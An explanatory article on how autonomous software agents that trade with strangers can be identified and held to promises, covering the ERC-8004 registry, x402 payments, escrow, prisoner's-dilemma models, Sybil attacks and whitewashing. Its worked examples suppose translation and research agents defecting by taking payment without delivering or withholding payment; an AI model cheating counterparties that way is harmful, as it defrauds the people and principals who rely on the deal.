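# Identity registries, commitment devices and cooperation mechanisms for autonomous agents

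## Why agents that do not know each other need registries and binding promises

Identity registries, commitment devices and cooperation mechanisms are ways to make deals work between software agents that know nothing about each other. An agent here is a software system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions such as purchases without approval for each step. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation whose money it spends. An identity registry is a public record that gives each agent a lasting identifier. A commitment device is anything that binds a party to a future action, or penalises departing from it, in a way that others can check beforehand. Cooperation mechanisms are a looser group, including mediators that decide for both sides, contracts that move money according to what each side does, and repeated dealings. Most of these ideas are older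 than language models, but they have become practical matters because agents have begun to trade with one another, at a scale and speed that *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) places beyond direct human oversight.

Suppose a research agent compiling a literature review for its principal finds a long report in Japanese and needs an English version. A translation agent, run by a company the research agent has never heard of, offers to do the job for 10 dollars. If the research agent (the client) pays first, the translation agent (the provider) can keep the money and send nothing, or send a careless translation that took almost no computing to produce. If the provider delivers first, the client can take the translation and never pay. Either act is a defection, meaning that it benefits the agent that commits it at the other's expense. The two agents have never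 dealt with each other before and may well never do so again.

### Finding and paying a stranger

The technology for such a deal already exists. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, is a standard for messages between agents. The translation agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it. The research agent reads the card and hands over the task without a human intermediary. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the standard. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, an agent can sign its card cryptographically, which lets a reader verify who issued the card but not whether the translations are any good.

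Agents can make the payment through x402, a protocol that came out of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and is named after a long-dormant web status code, 402 "Payment Required". Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, explains how it works. The client requests a resource, and the provider's server answers with code 402 and a price. The client then repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay, which an intermediary, the facilitator, checks before carrying out the payment. The Linux Foundation (2026), which in July 2026 launched a 40-member body to govern the protocol, describes it as open to cards as well as digital currencies. So far, nearly all the money that Hodge could trace has moved in USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token designed to hold the value of one dollar.

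These stablecoin payments take place on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain under fixed rules so that no single computer can alter past entries. Adding an entry costs a transaction fee, which the facilitator pays under x402. Anyone can take part by generating a pair of cryptographic keys, one public and one secret, without showing identification to a bank. Many blockchains also run smart contracts, programs that hold funds and carry out their rules automatically. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, gives a simple example. One agent hires another for a computation and deposits the payment in a smart contract. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the money. No such proof can show that a translation is good, so someone has to judge it.

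Plain x402 has no such holding step. The facilitator relays the transfer to the seller, and Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that it never returns funds. Developers have considered the opposite risk, that the provider goes unpaid. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how software projects responded to 376 reported problems and found that they handled failed payments by withholding the service until the money arrived. That protects the translation agent but not the research agent, which has to pay first.

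It is hard to say exactly how much money moves this way. Hodge, writing for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs in September 2026, counts about 52.7 million dollars in 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025. That total covers all traffic, including scripts running on timers, which leave the same trace as agents. Hodge then removes addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Of the remaining 25.62 million dollars, between 0.6% and 7.5%, or roughly 150,000 to 1.9 million dollars, appears to come from agents. This may be too low, because the test treats an address that always pays the same price as a script, and many agents may have only one supplier. But Ling and colleagues, who used a different method, also find a low minimum. On Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 payments, they found 44.1 million dollars in payments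 over 280 days to June 2026. More than half of that value went from a wallet to itself or around a closed group of wallets, and they could trace only 187,861 dollars to a seller listed in the protocol's public catalogue.

The payments are also tiny. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) collected records of 66.1 million payments between March and August 2026. The median was one cent, so a 10-dollar translation is a large purchase by comparison.

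### Where the usual safeguards give out

Human buyers and sellers can cheat each other too. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) point out that government-backed currency, credit cards and consumer-protection rules each address part of the problem, and that commerce would be crippled without such solutions. People also rely on brand names, reviews and the possibility of legal action. Ramji and colleagues argue that agents cannot use any of these efficiently. That claim is a little strong for brands and reviews, since an agent built on a language model can read both. But the agent cannot find a reputation where none exists, and anyone can list a new translation service under whatever description they like.

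Courts help even less. Xu writes that nobody can shame an agent into compliance, imprison it or meaningfully fine it. The research group could in theory sue the company behind a fraudulent translation agent instead, but it would first have to find that company. Hodge notes that declaring who owns an agent's address is voluntary and that most participants don't do it. Even if the group found the company, hardly anyone goes to court over 10 dollars, let alone one cent.

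Personal acquaintance fails for the simpler reason that many of the parties are brand new, so a provider that looks one up finds little history. In the third quarter of 2026, the median wallet (the address and keys from which an agent pays) made its first x402 payment 18 minutes after first receiving money, compared with 73 days in late 2025. These figures come from a study by the analysis firm Chainalysis, as summarised in wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*.

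Card payments come with some protection, but their fees are too high for very small deals. Jin and colleagues cite a standard American online rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents. That adds an affordable 59 cents to the translation, but on a one-cent payment the fixed part alone is thirty times the payment. Blockchain fees also matter at this size. Ramji and colleagues put the average fee at 1.7 cents, which is more than the median payment. Any safeguard with a fixed cost per deal has the same problem, so one that suits the translation may be useless for a one-cent database query.

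### The deal as a prisoner's dilemma

Game theory has a standard model for the two agents' position. Suppose the English text is worth 20 dollars to the client's principal and costs the provider 5 dollars in computing. At a price of 10 dollars, an honest exchange leaves the client 10 dollars better off and the provider 5. A client that pays and receives nothing loses 10 dollars, and one that gets the text free gains 20. A provider that works unpaid loses 5 dollars, and one that takes the money without working gains 10. The table shows these results on a separate scale for each agent, with 1 for no exchange and 2 for an honest one. A point is worth 10 dollars to the client and 5 to the provider, so the payoffs are the same for both. Each cell lists the client's payoff first.

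| | Provider translates | Provider sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Client pays** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Client does not pay** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma. We assume that the two agents meet once and that each acts without seeing what the other does. If the provider translates, the client gets 2 by paying and 3 by not paying. If the provider sends nothing, the client gets 0 by paying and 1 by not paying. Not paying is therefore the client's dominant action, meaning that it yields more than any alternative whatever the other player does. By the same comparison, sending nothing is the provider's dominant action. So both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if the provider had translated and the client had paid.

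Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which no player can gain by changing its own action alone. A client that switched to paying would drop from 1 to 0, and so would a provider that switched to translating. If both sides cooperate, either can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting, and if only one defects, the other can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting too.

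Taking turns does not help. If the client pays first, the provider gets 2 for translating and 3 for sending nothing, so it sends nothing. A client that expects this gets 0 for paying and 1 for not paying, so it never pays. If the provider has to deliver first, the client has the same incentive to withhold payment, so the provider never delivers. Talk does not help either, as Dafoe and colleagues stress, because neither agent is short of information. The provider can offer assurances, but they do not change any of the payoffs in the table.

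All this assumes that both agents pursue their own payoff. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cautions that nobody can be sure what a trained agent is optimising. Some translation agents would no doubt deliver even if cheating would earn them more, but the client cannot tell which ones. An honest client gets 2 from a provider that delivers, 0 from one that does not, and 1 from staying out, so it should pay only if it thinks delivery is more likely than not. It may have no grounds for thinking so about a stranger.

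### What identity, reputation and commitment change

Identity alone does not change these payoffs. A translation agent with a lasting identifier in a registry still gets 3 by cheating and 2 by working. But a cheated client can now record the loss under that identifier, and the next client can look up what the agent did before.

Reputation can deter a provider from cheating if clients consult the record and refuse any provider that has cheated. Cheating brings the provider one extra point now, worth 5 dollars, but each later deal it loses leaves it with 1 point instead of 2. Losing one deal cancels the gain, and losing a second leaves the provider worse off, if it values later income as much as present income. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as an asset that a party can put up as collateral in passing encounters. This works only if the record is true and the provider cannot drop its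 identifier and register again under a new one, and neither condition is easy to secure.

Commitment devices change the present deal, so they can work even if the agents never deal with each other again. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which change the incentives for an action, from "hard" ones, which remove an action. A penalty is a soft device. If the provider stands to lose more than 5 dollars for failing to deliver, its payoff of 3 in the table falls below 2 and its payoff of 1 falls below 0, so translating becomes its dominant action. The client, whose point is worth 10 dollars, needs a penalty above 10 dollars. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the payment until the work meets stated conditions, is closer to a hard device, because a client that has already deposited the money can no longer take the text and keep its 10 dollars.

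Whether a binding promise produces cooperation depends on its terms. If the client binds itself to pay unconditionally, the provider does best by sending nothing and collecting 3. If the client binds itself to pay if and only if the provider translates, the provider gets 2 for translating and 1 for not translating, so it translates. Dafoe and colleagues conclude that a conditional commitment by one player is enough to resolve the dilemma, but an unconditional one is not. They add that conditional commitments are typically much harder to construct. In the translation case, something has to establish whether the provider translated, and the client must not be able to dispute that finding afterwards.

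### From a research agenda to Ethereum proposals

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, written for a workshop in December 2020, Dafoe and colleagues argued that cooperation deserved its own research field within artificial intelligence. They listed commitment as one of four capabilities the field should study, along with understanding, communication and institutions. They gave only a few lines to smart contracts, as a way to make contractual commitments without a central authority.

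Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) developed those few lines into a research programme in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*. Several of them worked at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, or at Flashbots, a company that studies how traders exploit the ordering of blockchain transactions. They argued that most existing approaches either rely on policy and regulation, which are too slow for encounters among algorithms, or assume a central mediator that everyone can trust. Blockchains already ran commitment devices with large sums at stake, and researchers could learn from past attacks on them. They therefore urged researchers to test cooperative agents on blockchains, under real incentives, instead of in insulated simulations.

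In September 2025, the economists Hadfield and Koh asked what institutions and legal infrastructure a market of agents would need. In the same month, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind imagined a robot that pays a second robot to carry out a task nearby, while the second buys advice from a third agent on whether the price is fair. They want people to design such markets deliberately, with some insulation from the human economy so that a crash in one does not spread to the other. Xu, writing in February 2026, instead wants agents to hold assets and identities independently of any human and trade as economic peers. Although their aims conflict, both plans call for verifiable credentials and a dependable record of who did what.

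In 2025, Marco De Rossi, Davide Crapis, Jordan Ellis and Erik Reppel proposed ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard that provides registries for agents' identities and for feedback about them. Crapis, who also worked on the 2023 paper with Sun, co-wrote ERC-8183, a 2026 proposal for escrow in which an evaluator decides whether the provider did the work.

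## What an agent's identity is and what a registry records

A client that wants to look up what a translation agent did last week needs a way to tell that it is dealing with the same agent this week. This is rarely hard with people, because a person has one body and usually an official identity document, but software has neither. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, point out that operators can copy agents and run them at machine speed, and that thousands of agents may have an identical structure.

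### Four meanings of "the same agent"

The client could mean that both agents hold the same cryptographic key. Whoever has the secret half of a key pair can sign messages, and anyone with the public half can check the signatures. If two messages pass the check, they were signed with the same secret key. A stranger can establish this almost instantly without trusting anybody, so registries start from it. But a secret key is only a long number, which its holder can copy, lose or sell.

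The client could also mean the same running deployment, which is one program on some server with its own memory, tools and web address. Other possibilities are the same model and instructions, meaning the language model that does the translating and its prompt, or the same principal, the company that takes the money and might refund it. These can vary independently. The company can move its program to a new server and keep the key, change the model overnight, or sell ten differently named agents that all run on one model. Which of them matters depends on what the client wants to know. Last week's good translations are a guide to this week's mainly if the model and instructions are unchanged, whereas the chance of a refund depends on the principal.

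An identifier also differs from a credential and from authorisation to act. An identifier is a name that refers to one thing, such as "agent 4,205 on Base", and contains no claim about it. A credential is a signed statement about that thing, for instance that agent 4,205 passed a test in Japanese, and is only as trustworthy as its signer. Authorisation is permission from a principal to do particular things. The research group might let its agent spend up to 50 dollars a week on translations. A provider that has verified the agent's identifier still doesn't know whether the agent is authorised to place a 200-dollar order.

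### Registering under ERC-8004

ERC-8004's Identity Registry is a smart contract that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By September, more than twenty blockchains had a copy, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from the infrastructure company Alchemy.

The operator registers the translation agent by sending the contract a single transaction. The contract creates, or "mints", a token and assigns it to the address that sent the transaction. The token follows ERC-721, the standard behind NFTs, so it is unique and its holder can transfer it. The contract numbers its tokens in order, but each blockchain has its own registry with its own numbering, so the agent's full identifier combines the blockchain's number (8453 for Base), the registry's address and the token's number. The operator does not have to supply a name, a website or evidence that any agent exists.

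The operator can also attach a link, at registration or later, to a description called the registration file. The file gives the agent's name, what it does and the web addresses where others can reach it, and it can list the agent's registrations on other blockchains. Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026) recommends hosting the file on IPFS, a storage network that derives a file's address from its contents, so that an altered file gets a different address. On an ordinary web server, the operator can change the file without changing the link, or the file can disappear. The token's owner can replace the link at any time, but the blockchain keeps a log of every earlier link.

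The registry also records the agent's wallet, the address where the agent receives payment and whose key it uses to sign. The contract initially sets this to the owner's address. To name a different wallet, the owner must submit a signature made with that wallet's key, which stops owners from listing a wallet that belongs to somebody else. Quicknode explains that having two addresses lets the owner's key stay in safe storage while the running agent holds a working key. The working key is easier to steal, but the owner can replace it without giving up the identifier. A client that wants to know whether the agent signed a message should therefore check the signature against the wallet's address, not the owner's. The signature submitted to list a wallet shows only that the holder of its key agreed to the listing, not that the money will reach the company named in the registration file.

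The owner can transfer the token. The number, the link and any feedback about the agent go with it, but the contract erases the wallet entry. A client that checks the registry before paying will find no payment address until the new owner sets one.

The original design, in the August 2025 draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), registered each agent with a web domain and a blockchain address. The agent's description had to sit at a fixed place on that domain. Because a smart contract cannot read a website by itself, the draft left users to check that the domain and the registration matched. A participant in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread objected that anybody could register a non-existent agent under someone else's domain, and the real owner would later find the name taken. A later revision on Ethereum's standards site replaced the domain with a token but let owners enter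 a payment address without any proof. The deployed contracts added a proof requirement and erase the address when the token is transferred. They also allow an optional domain check, which is described in Chain.Love's *ERC-8004*, the documentation for one copy of the contracts. The operator places a file at a set location on its website, and anyone can compare that file with the registration. Singh notes that the standard is still a draft and may change again.

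### Four hard cases

If the company behind the translation agent replaces its model with a cheaper and worse one, the owner, link and wallet recorded on the blockchain stay the same. A client can still verify that it is dealing with the same key holder, but not that the reviews it reads are about the model that will translate its report. The registration file may name a model, but the owner wrote the file, so the client has to trust the owner's claim. Honest upgrades cause the same problem, and Singh warns that a model update can change an agent's behaviour overnight.

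How much a change of model matters depends on what the record is for. If clients use the record to predict quality, the change makes it misleading. If the record is meant to give the company something to lose, it may be enough that the owner stays the same, because a company that switches to a bad model will collect bad reviews under an identifier it wants to keep.

The company can run a thousand copies of its agent behind one identifier, all with the same web address and key. A valid signature then shows that the signer had the key, but not which copy signed or whether someone else did. The company can also register each copy separately, which gives it a thousand identifiers with blank records. Nothing in the registry connects them except perhaps a common owner, and the company can avoid that by using a different owner address for each copy.

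Operators register agents in bulk. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain (BSC) up to 13 May 2026. On Ethereum, 446 transactions produced 15,607 identifiers, almost half of that chain's total, and the largest batch contained 182. Many agents also share a description. Of 173,473 registered agents, 98,702 had a usable description, and the 50 most common texts covered 77.3% of those. Agents with the same description don't necessarily run the same program, but many probably do.

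One agent can also end up with several identifiers for innocent reasons. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, describes its developer's own agent, which runs on three blockchains and has a separate token number and reputation score on each. No chain holds proof that the three registrations belong to the same agent. The registration file has a list of other registrations, but the contract never verifies it.

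If the company sells its identifier, the buyer gets the good record as well. This is deliberate, and Quicknode explains that a token tied permanently to one owner would have ruled out legitimate handovers, such as when one firm buys another and takes over its agents. Singh warns that anyone can buy an old identifier with a clean history, and advises clients to check for changes of ownership before they trust it. The registry records that a transfer took place and when, but not whether the new owner runs the same agent or is even a different party, since a company may just have moved the token to a safer wallet.

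Control can also pass to someone else without a transfer. The seller can hand over the secret key, although the seller may keep a copy. The owner may also be a smart contract whose controllers change. ERC-8217, a proposal on Ethereum's standards site, would make such changes routine by binding a registration to some other token. Whoever owns that token controls the agent, and transferring it doesn't change the owner in the ERC-8004 registry. The binding is public, but a client has to know to look for it.

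The last case is an agent that acts for many principals, such as a purchasing agent that a platform runs for 500 customers. The token has one owner, presumably the platform. A provider can verify that the platform's agent placed an order, but not which customer the order was for or whether that customer allowed it. The type of owner also varies between platforms. Xiong and colleagues found that an account linked to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 tokens and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses, which may belong to customers. The platform UniAgent instead keeps 1,243 tokens in a shared contract, so the contract is their owner.

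An agent's permission to act has to come from something other than its identity record. A draft standard called ERC-8226, which its developers announced in the *ERC-8004* thread, lets a verified principal grant an agent authority limited in scope, time and amount. The contract that issues a regulated token would check this mandate before carrying out a transfer the agent had started. The draft works with any identity system, which is consistent with keeping identity and permission separate.

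### Other designs on the same cases

Agents can use web domains instead of a blockchain registry. An A2A agent card, the description file introduced earlier, sits at a standard path on the operator's website, so a client that knows the domain can find it. In *Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)*, Nemethi (2026) proposes putting the agent's address in the domain's entry in DNS, the directory computers use to look up domain names. In both designs, only someone who controls the domain can publish the description. If a well-known translation company lists an agent on its own site, the client learns something about the principal that it could not learn from a token number, but a domain registered yesterday by a stranger is hardly more informative than a token. Unlike the blockchain, a website also doesn't keep a public log of earlier versions.

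Decentralized identifiers (DIDs) remove the need for a domain. Ramil and colleagues describe a DID as an identifier that its owner creates from a public key. It leads to a document that lists the owner's public keys and the addresses where others can reach the owner. A DID by itself proves only control of a key, so other claims about the agent require verifiable credentials. An issuer signs a claim about the agent, the agent holds and presents it, and a verifier checks the signature and whether the issuer has revoked the claim. A business register could certify who operates the translation agent, and a testing firm could certify which model it runs. If the operator later changes the model, the testing firm's credential remains valid until the firm finds out and revokes it.

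Ramil and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier framework, which stores a fingerprint of the model but relies on an outside issuer to vouch for it. Anyone who compromised that issuer could have it certify a different model. Their alternative, the ABCD framework, has four layers. The algorithmic layer holds a hash of the model, a short code computed from the model file that changes if the file does. The behavioural layer tracks how the agent performs over time. The cryptographic layer is a DID, and the delegation layer is a time-limited authorisation that ties the agent's actions to a human principal. A mismatch between the agent's behaviour and its declared model is treated as a sign of tampering. Ramil and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that this check reveals a swapped model without help from an issuer.

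The framework has to rely mostly on the behavioural layer to check which model an agent is running. A hash identifies a file but does not show that the file produced the translation, so an operator could publish the hash of a good model while running a bad one. Many operators also rent a model over the internet and have no file to hash. Special hardware can attest which program a computer is running, but the framework leaves it out so that more agents can take part. Behaviour is harder to fake than a hash but also harder to interpret. A cheap model might match the declared one on whatever the framework measures and do worse on everything else, while an honest upgrade would look like tampering until the operator declared it.

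*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) addresses the client's problem more directly by proposing to test each agent's claimed abilities and its security, and to record proof of the result on a blockchain. Tools and services would also get identities and tests. The blockchain would hold only hashes and ownership records, while central servers would keep the descriptions, search functions and reputation data. A reader could detect an altered description by comparing it with its hash. The hash would not help if the servers left an agent out of the search results, so users would again have to trust the company that runs them. A test would provide valuable evidence about the translation agent, but it would cover only the version running that day and would have to be repeated after every change of model.

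The table compares these designs with ERC-8004. Its entries are based on how each design works, because none of the proposals has been through all four cases in practice.

| | Model swapped | Agent copied | Identifier sold | Many principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERC-8004** | No trace | One identifier or many, as the operator likes | Public transfer, and the record follows | Only the token's owner is visible |
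| **File on a web domain** | No trace unless the operator edits the file | Copies can share a domain or use several | Buyer can go on publishing under the old name | Only the domain is visible |
| **DID with credentials** | Visible once an issuer notices and revokes | A credential can name the copies' common operator | No trace if the seller hands over the key | A credential can name the principal and the limits |
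| **ABCD** | Behaviour may give it away | Copies share a model hash, as do other users of that model | Buyer needs a new delegation | Each principal can sign a delegation |
| **TessIndex** | Old test results no longer apply | Identical copies pass the same tests | Ownership history is public | Owner and creator are visible |

The table omits federated indexes, which let a client search many registries at once, because their entries would mostly repeat those of the registries they cover. Goenka and colleagues describe the NANDA Index as holding a short entry for each agent that leads to a fuller, cryptographically verifiable record, and the Agent Name Service as a directory modelled on DNS, with certificates and periodic renewal. HOL's *State of AI Agents* (2026) reported 104,504 agents from 15 registries in March 2026, including 18,344 from ERC-8004. A federated index could link the agent's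 three identifiers on three blockchains if its operator proved control of all three, but it cannot reveal a model swap that none of the underlying registries recorded.

### How much a registry should check

ERC-8004 checks very little, and its supporters regard this as a strength. Singh argues that today's trust systems all depend on a company in the middle, such as the marketplace that stores the reviews or the card network that reverses a payment. Agents that work across many companies and countries have no such company in common. If a registry judged its entrants, whoever did the judging could shut out competitors or go out of business. Ramil and colleagues want far more checking, but they still reject centrally issued identifiers because agents appear and disappear too fast, on platforms that do not trust each other.

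A thin registry also lets others build on it. Under ERC-8126, another proposal on Ethereum's standards site, outside firms check an agent and attach their findings to its ERC-8004 number. Clients can pay for more checking when more is at stake. ERC-8004 contrasts ordering a pizza with getting a medical diagnosis. If an agent translates thousands of reports, testing its Japanese might be worth paying for.

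Much of what should be built on the registry does not exist yet. ERC-8004 provides for a Validation Registry, in which independent checkers would record whether an agent's work was sound, but Singh reports that its developers withdrew it for rework and that the official deployment lacked it in September 2026. According to Ethereum's standards site, the protocol cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised abilities work, or that the agent is not malicious. Goenka and colleagues write that existing systems cannot trace an action back through the agents involved to the human who authorised it. A listing may do harm if clients take it to mean that somebody has vetted the agent.

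These objections are more a reason not to rely on the registry alone than a reason not to have one. More thorough checks need a lasting identifier to attach to, and requiring them of everyone would exclude most small sellers. But the research agent has to decide today, and unless the translation company has also linked its domain or obtained credentials, the agent can learn from the registry only who holds the token, what the token's owners have chosen to publish, and which key will receive its 10 dollars.

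### Counting registrations

Lehmann's *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (2026) gives the highest published count, 1,172,447 registrations, from an undated live counter. The data site ASPERN showed 941,317 in October 2026. By either count, registrations have grown rapidly since May, when Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 on the three chains they studied. BSC had 90,145 of those, and Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* has since listed a BSC agent numbered 357,491.

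These are counts of tokens, and a token can exist without an agent behind it. Xiong and colleagues found that 53% of the identifiers on Ethereum and 37% of those on Base had never had a link to a registration file, and few of the rest offered a live service. Lehmann counts 87,754 registrations with a valid file that anyone can retrieve, about 7.5% of the total. ASPERN finds 203,619 with a readable file, or 22%. ASPERN has the lower total but more than twice as many readable files, so the two studies must cover different blockchains or apply different tests. Token counts can also understate the number of agents, because a thousand copies behind one identifier count once.

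The number of owners is just as hard to interpret. ASPERN reports 703,467 distinct owners, but these are addresses, not people or companies. On Ethereum, the top 1% of owning addresses hold 58.5% of the agents, according to Xiong and colleagues. On BSC they hold only 12.1%, but that doesn't necessarily mean participation is broader. Two standard texts account for 85.2% of the BSC agents that have a usable description, and most of these agents advertise trading. A run of entries named "Ave.ai Trading Agent" in Quicknode's explorer suggests that a trading app may be registering one agent for each customer, but a single operator with tens of thousands of addresses would produce the same pattern.

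## False identities and identities that can be thrown away

ERC-8004's Identity Registry lists addresses and not the people behind them, so a dishonest operator can abuse it in two ways. In a Sybil attack, the operator controls many identities and presents them as independent parties. For example, the translation company might register fifty client agents to praise its work. In whitewashing, the operator cheats under one identity, abandons it and returns under a new one. The translation company might take the research agent's 10 dollars, send nothing and reopen the next day under another name.

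A limit of one active identity per operator would stop the fifty false clients but not the company that drops each name before taking the next, because whitewashing needs only one identity at a time. Distrust of new names discourages whitewashing, since the operator has to earn trust again under each new name. It is weaker against a Sybil attack planned in advance, because the operator can register fifty names today and wait until they are all old enough to be trusted.

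### Telling many strangers from one

The term "Sybil attack" comes from research on peer-to-peer networks, in which ordinary computers store files for each other. Such a network keeps copies of a file on several computers so that no single hostile computer can destroy it. If one computer poses as all of them, it can destroy every copy. Douceur (2002) argued in *The Sybil Attack* that a network without a central authority to vouch for identities cannot rule out this attack, except under conditions that no large network meets.

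His assumptions favor the defender. Every message arrives within a known time, and nobody can forge an identity because each is derived from a cryptographic key. Honest participants present one identity each, and dishonest ones present as many as they can. Without an authority, a participant can tell whether two identities belong to different parties only by testing them or relying on others who have tested them.

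A direct test of whether two identities belong to different parties has to be a task that two parties can complete but one cannot, such as solving puzzles that take a lot of computing to solve but very little to check. The puzzles must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so a party with a hundred times as much computing power can solve a hundred in the time allowed and pass as a hundred parties. The tests must also be simultaneous, because otherwise even a weak computer can pass them one after another under any number of names. Storage tests partly avoid this requirement, because a checker can give each identity a large amount of random data to store and keep asking for pieces of it later. However, the data fills most of the disk space that participants could have used for other purposes.

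Relying on others to vouch for an identity has similar problems. Suppose participants accept any identity for which ten accepted identities vouch. An attacker with ten accepted identities can use them to vouch for as many more as it likes. If honest participants run their tests at different times, the attacker does not need those first ten. With 1,000 honest participants, a single weak computer can divide them into 100 groups of ten and present a different identity to each group. It ends up with 100 identities, each vouched for by ten honest participants.

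Douceur concludes that a network without an authority would need participants to have nearly identical resources, everyone to test all identities at the same time, and more participants to vouch for an identity than there are dishonest participants. A market for agents does not meet the first condition, because a student's laptop and a cloud company's data centre can both be legitimate participants.

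The argument does not rule out making false identities expensive. At one cent each, a million of them cost 10,000 dollars, which may be enough protection when there is little to steal. The authority can also be hidden. Douceur mentions a storage network that identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and so depended on the body that allocates those addresses. He warns that an unrelated change to the address system could accidentally remove the protection. ERC-8004 has no explicit or hidden authority, because it accepts any blockchain address that pays the transaction fee.

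### The price of free names

Whitewashing works because other participants cannot tell a cheat with a new name from an honest newcomer. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) model the consequences with players who meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, a fixed fraction of players leave and newcomers replace them. A public record shows what every name has done, but players can take a new name between rounds without losing any points.

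If nobody can change names, players can all follow the rule of cooperating except against a player who broke the rule in the previous round. A defector gains 1 point now but loses 2 in the next round if it is still in the game, so players have no incentive to defect.

If agents can easily take new names, a defector can avoid the loss that would otherwise follow by returning as a newcomer. Agents therefore gain by defecting as long as newcomers are treated as well as established players.

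The players could instead all stop cooperating after any defection, which would deter cheating without singling out newcomers. But one mistake or one malicious player would then end cooperation for good, and in a large population somebody defects by mistake in almost every round. Letting cooperation resume after a while doesn't help, because the next mistake would end it again at once.

The remaining option is to make a new name worth less than an established one by at least the amount a player can gain from defecting. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who defect against them just often enough to make starting again under a new name unattractive. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, it is enough for established players to defect against newcomers in about 58% of rounds. Honest newcomers are treated the same way, because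 nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

Real markets impose dues on newcomers. An eBay seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, and when people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send first. A new translation agent might have to deliver its work before it is paid, or charge less.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does substantially better when the population is large and players occasionally make mistakes. If a fraction α of players leaves after each round, the average payoff per round cannot rise much above 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under fixed names. Players lose about 5% of what they could have earned when α is 0.1 and they stay for ten rounds on average, and about 14% when α is 0.25 and they stay for four. Each player loses roughly half a point in total, regardless of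 how long they stay, so the loss is a larger share of earnings in markets where participants come and go quickly, as many agents do.

The model assumes that the public record is true and that each player uses one name at a time. It therefore covers whitewashing, where a player escapes a bad record by taking a new name, but not Sybil attacks, where one player uses several names at once. A market with forged records could do worse than the model predicts.

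### What it costs to replace a name

Suppose an established translation agent earns 4 dollars a period after costs. An agent with a new name earns 1 dollar in each of its first ten periods and 4 dollars after that. The discount factor is 0.95, meaning that a dollar due next period is worth 95 cents now. An operator that cheats today and starts again under a new name next period gives up 3 dollars in each of the next ten periods:

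3 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁰) ≈ 22.87 dollars

Any fee for the new name comes on top. If clients could exclude the operator permanently, it would lose all its later earnings:

4 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 4 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 76 dollars

Cheating pays when the one-off gain exceeds the resulting loss, which depends on whether the operator can replace its name or is permanently excluded. An operator that takes a client's 10 dollars without doing the translation saves 5 dollars in computing, which is too little to justify losing an established name. An operator that collects payment for five orders before anyone can complain gains 25 dollars, and comes out ahead if it can replace its name. Under permanent exclusion, it would need to cheat on sixteen orders to come out ahead.

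The ten lean periods also cost every honest newcomer about 24.08 dollars, slightly more than the cheat loses, because the newcomer's lean periods start one period sooner. Extending the trial to twenty periods would raise the cheat's loss to 36.57 dollars and the honest newcomer's to 38.49 dollars.

Even then, an agent at the start of its trial has little to lose. If it cheats in its first period and takes another name, it finishes its trial only one period later. With a ten-period trial, that delay costs it 3 dollars ten periods from now, which is worth 1.80 dollars today. A client that pays such an agent in advance takes a real risk even on a single 10-dollar order.

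### Names that are free but cannot be replaced

A fee for each name can replace the dues, but Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor but honest participants. They prefer once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, which an intermediary issues to each person at most once per field of activity, or arena. People can still use ordinary names, but others have good reason to distrust anyone who does, because that person can still abandon the name and disappear. In their model, everyone therefore chooses the irreplaceable name, and cooperation returns to the level possible under fixed names.

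The intermediary has to know who is applying, so that it can refuse a second request, but it does not need to know which name the applicant will use. Friedman and Resnick hide the name with a blind signature, which they explain by analogy. The applicant writes the new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with a piece of carbon paper, and signs the outside. The intermediary checks the applicant's signature and adds its own without opening the envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet, which the applicant can then show to anyone. In the electronic version, the name is a public key, and multiplying it by a random number replaces the envelope. The intermediary might still guess the name by watching for one that appears just after a request, so a cautious applicant waits before using it.

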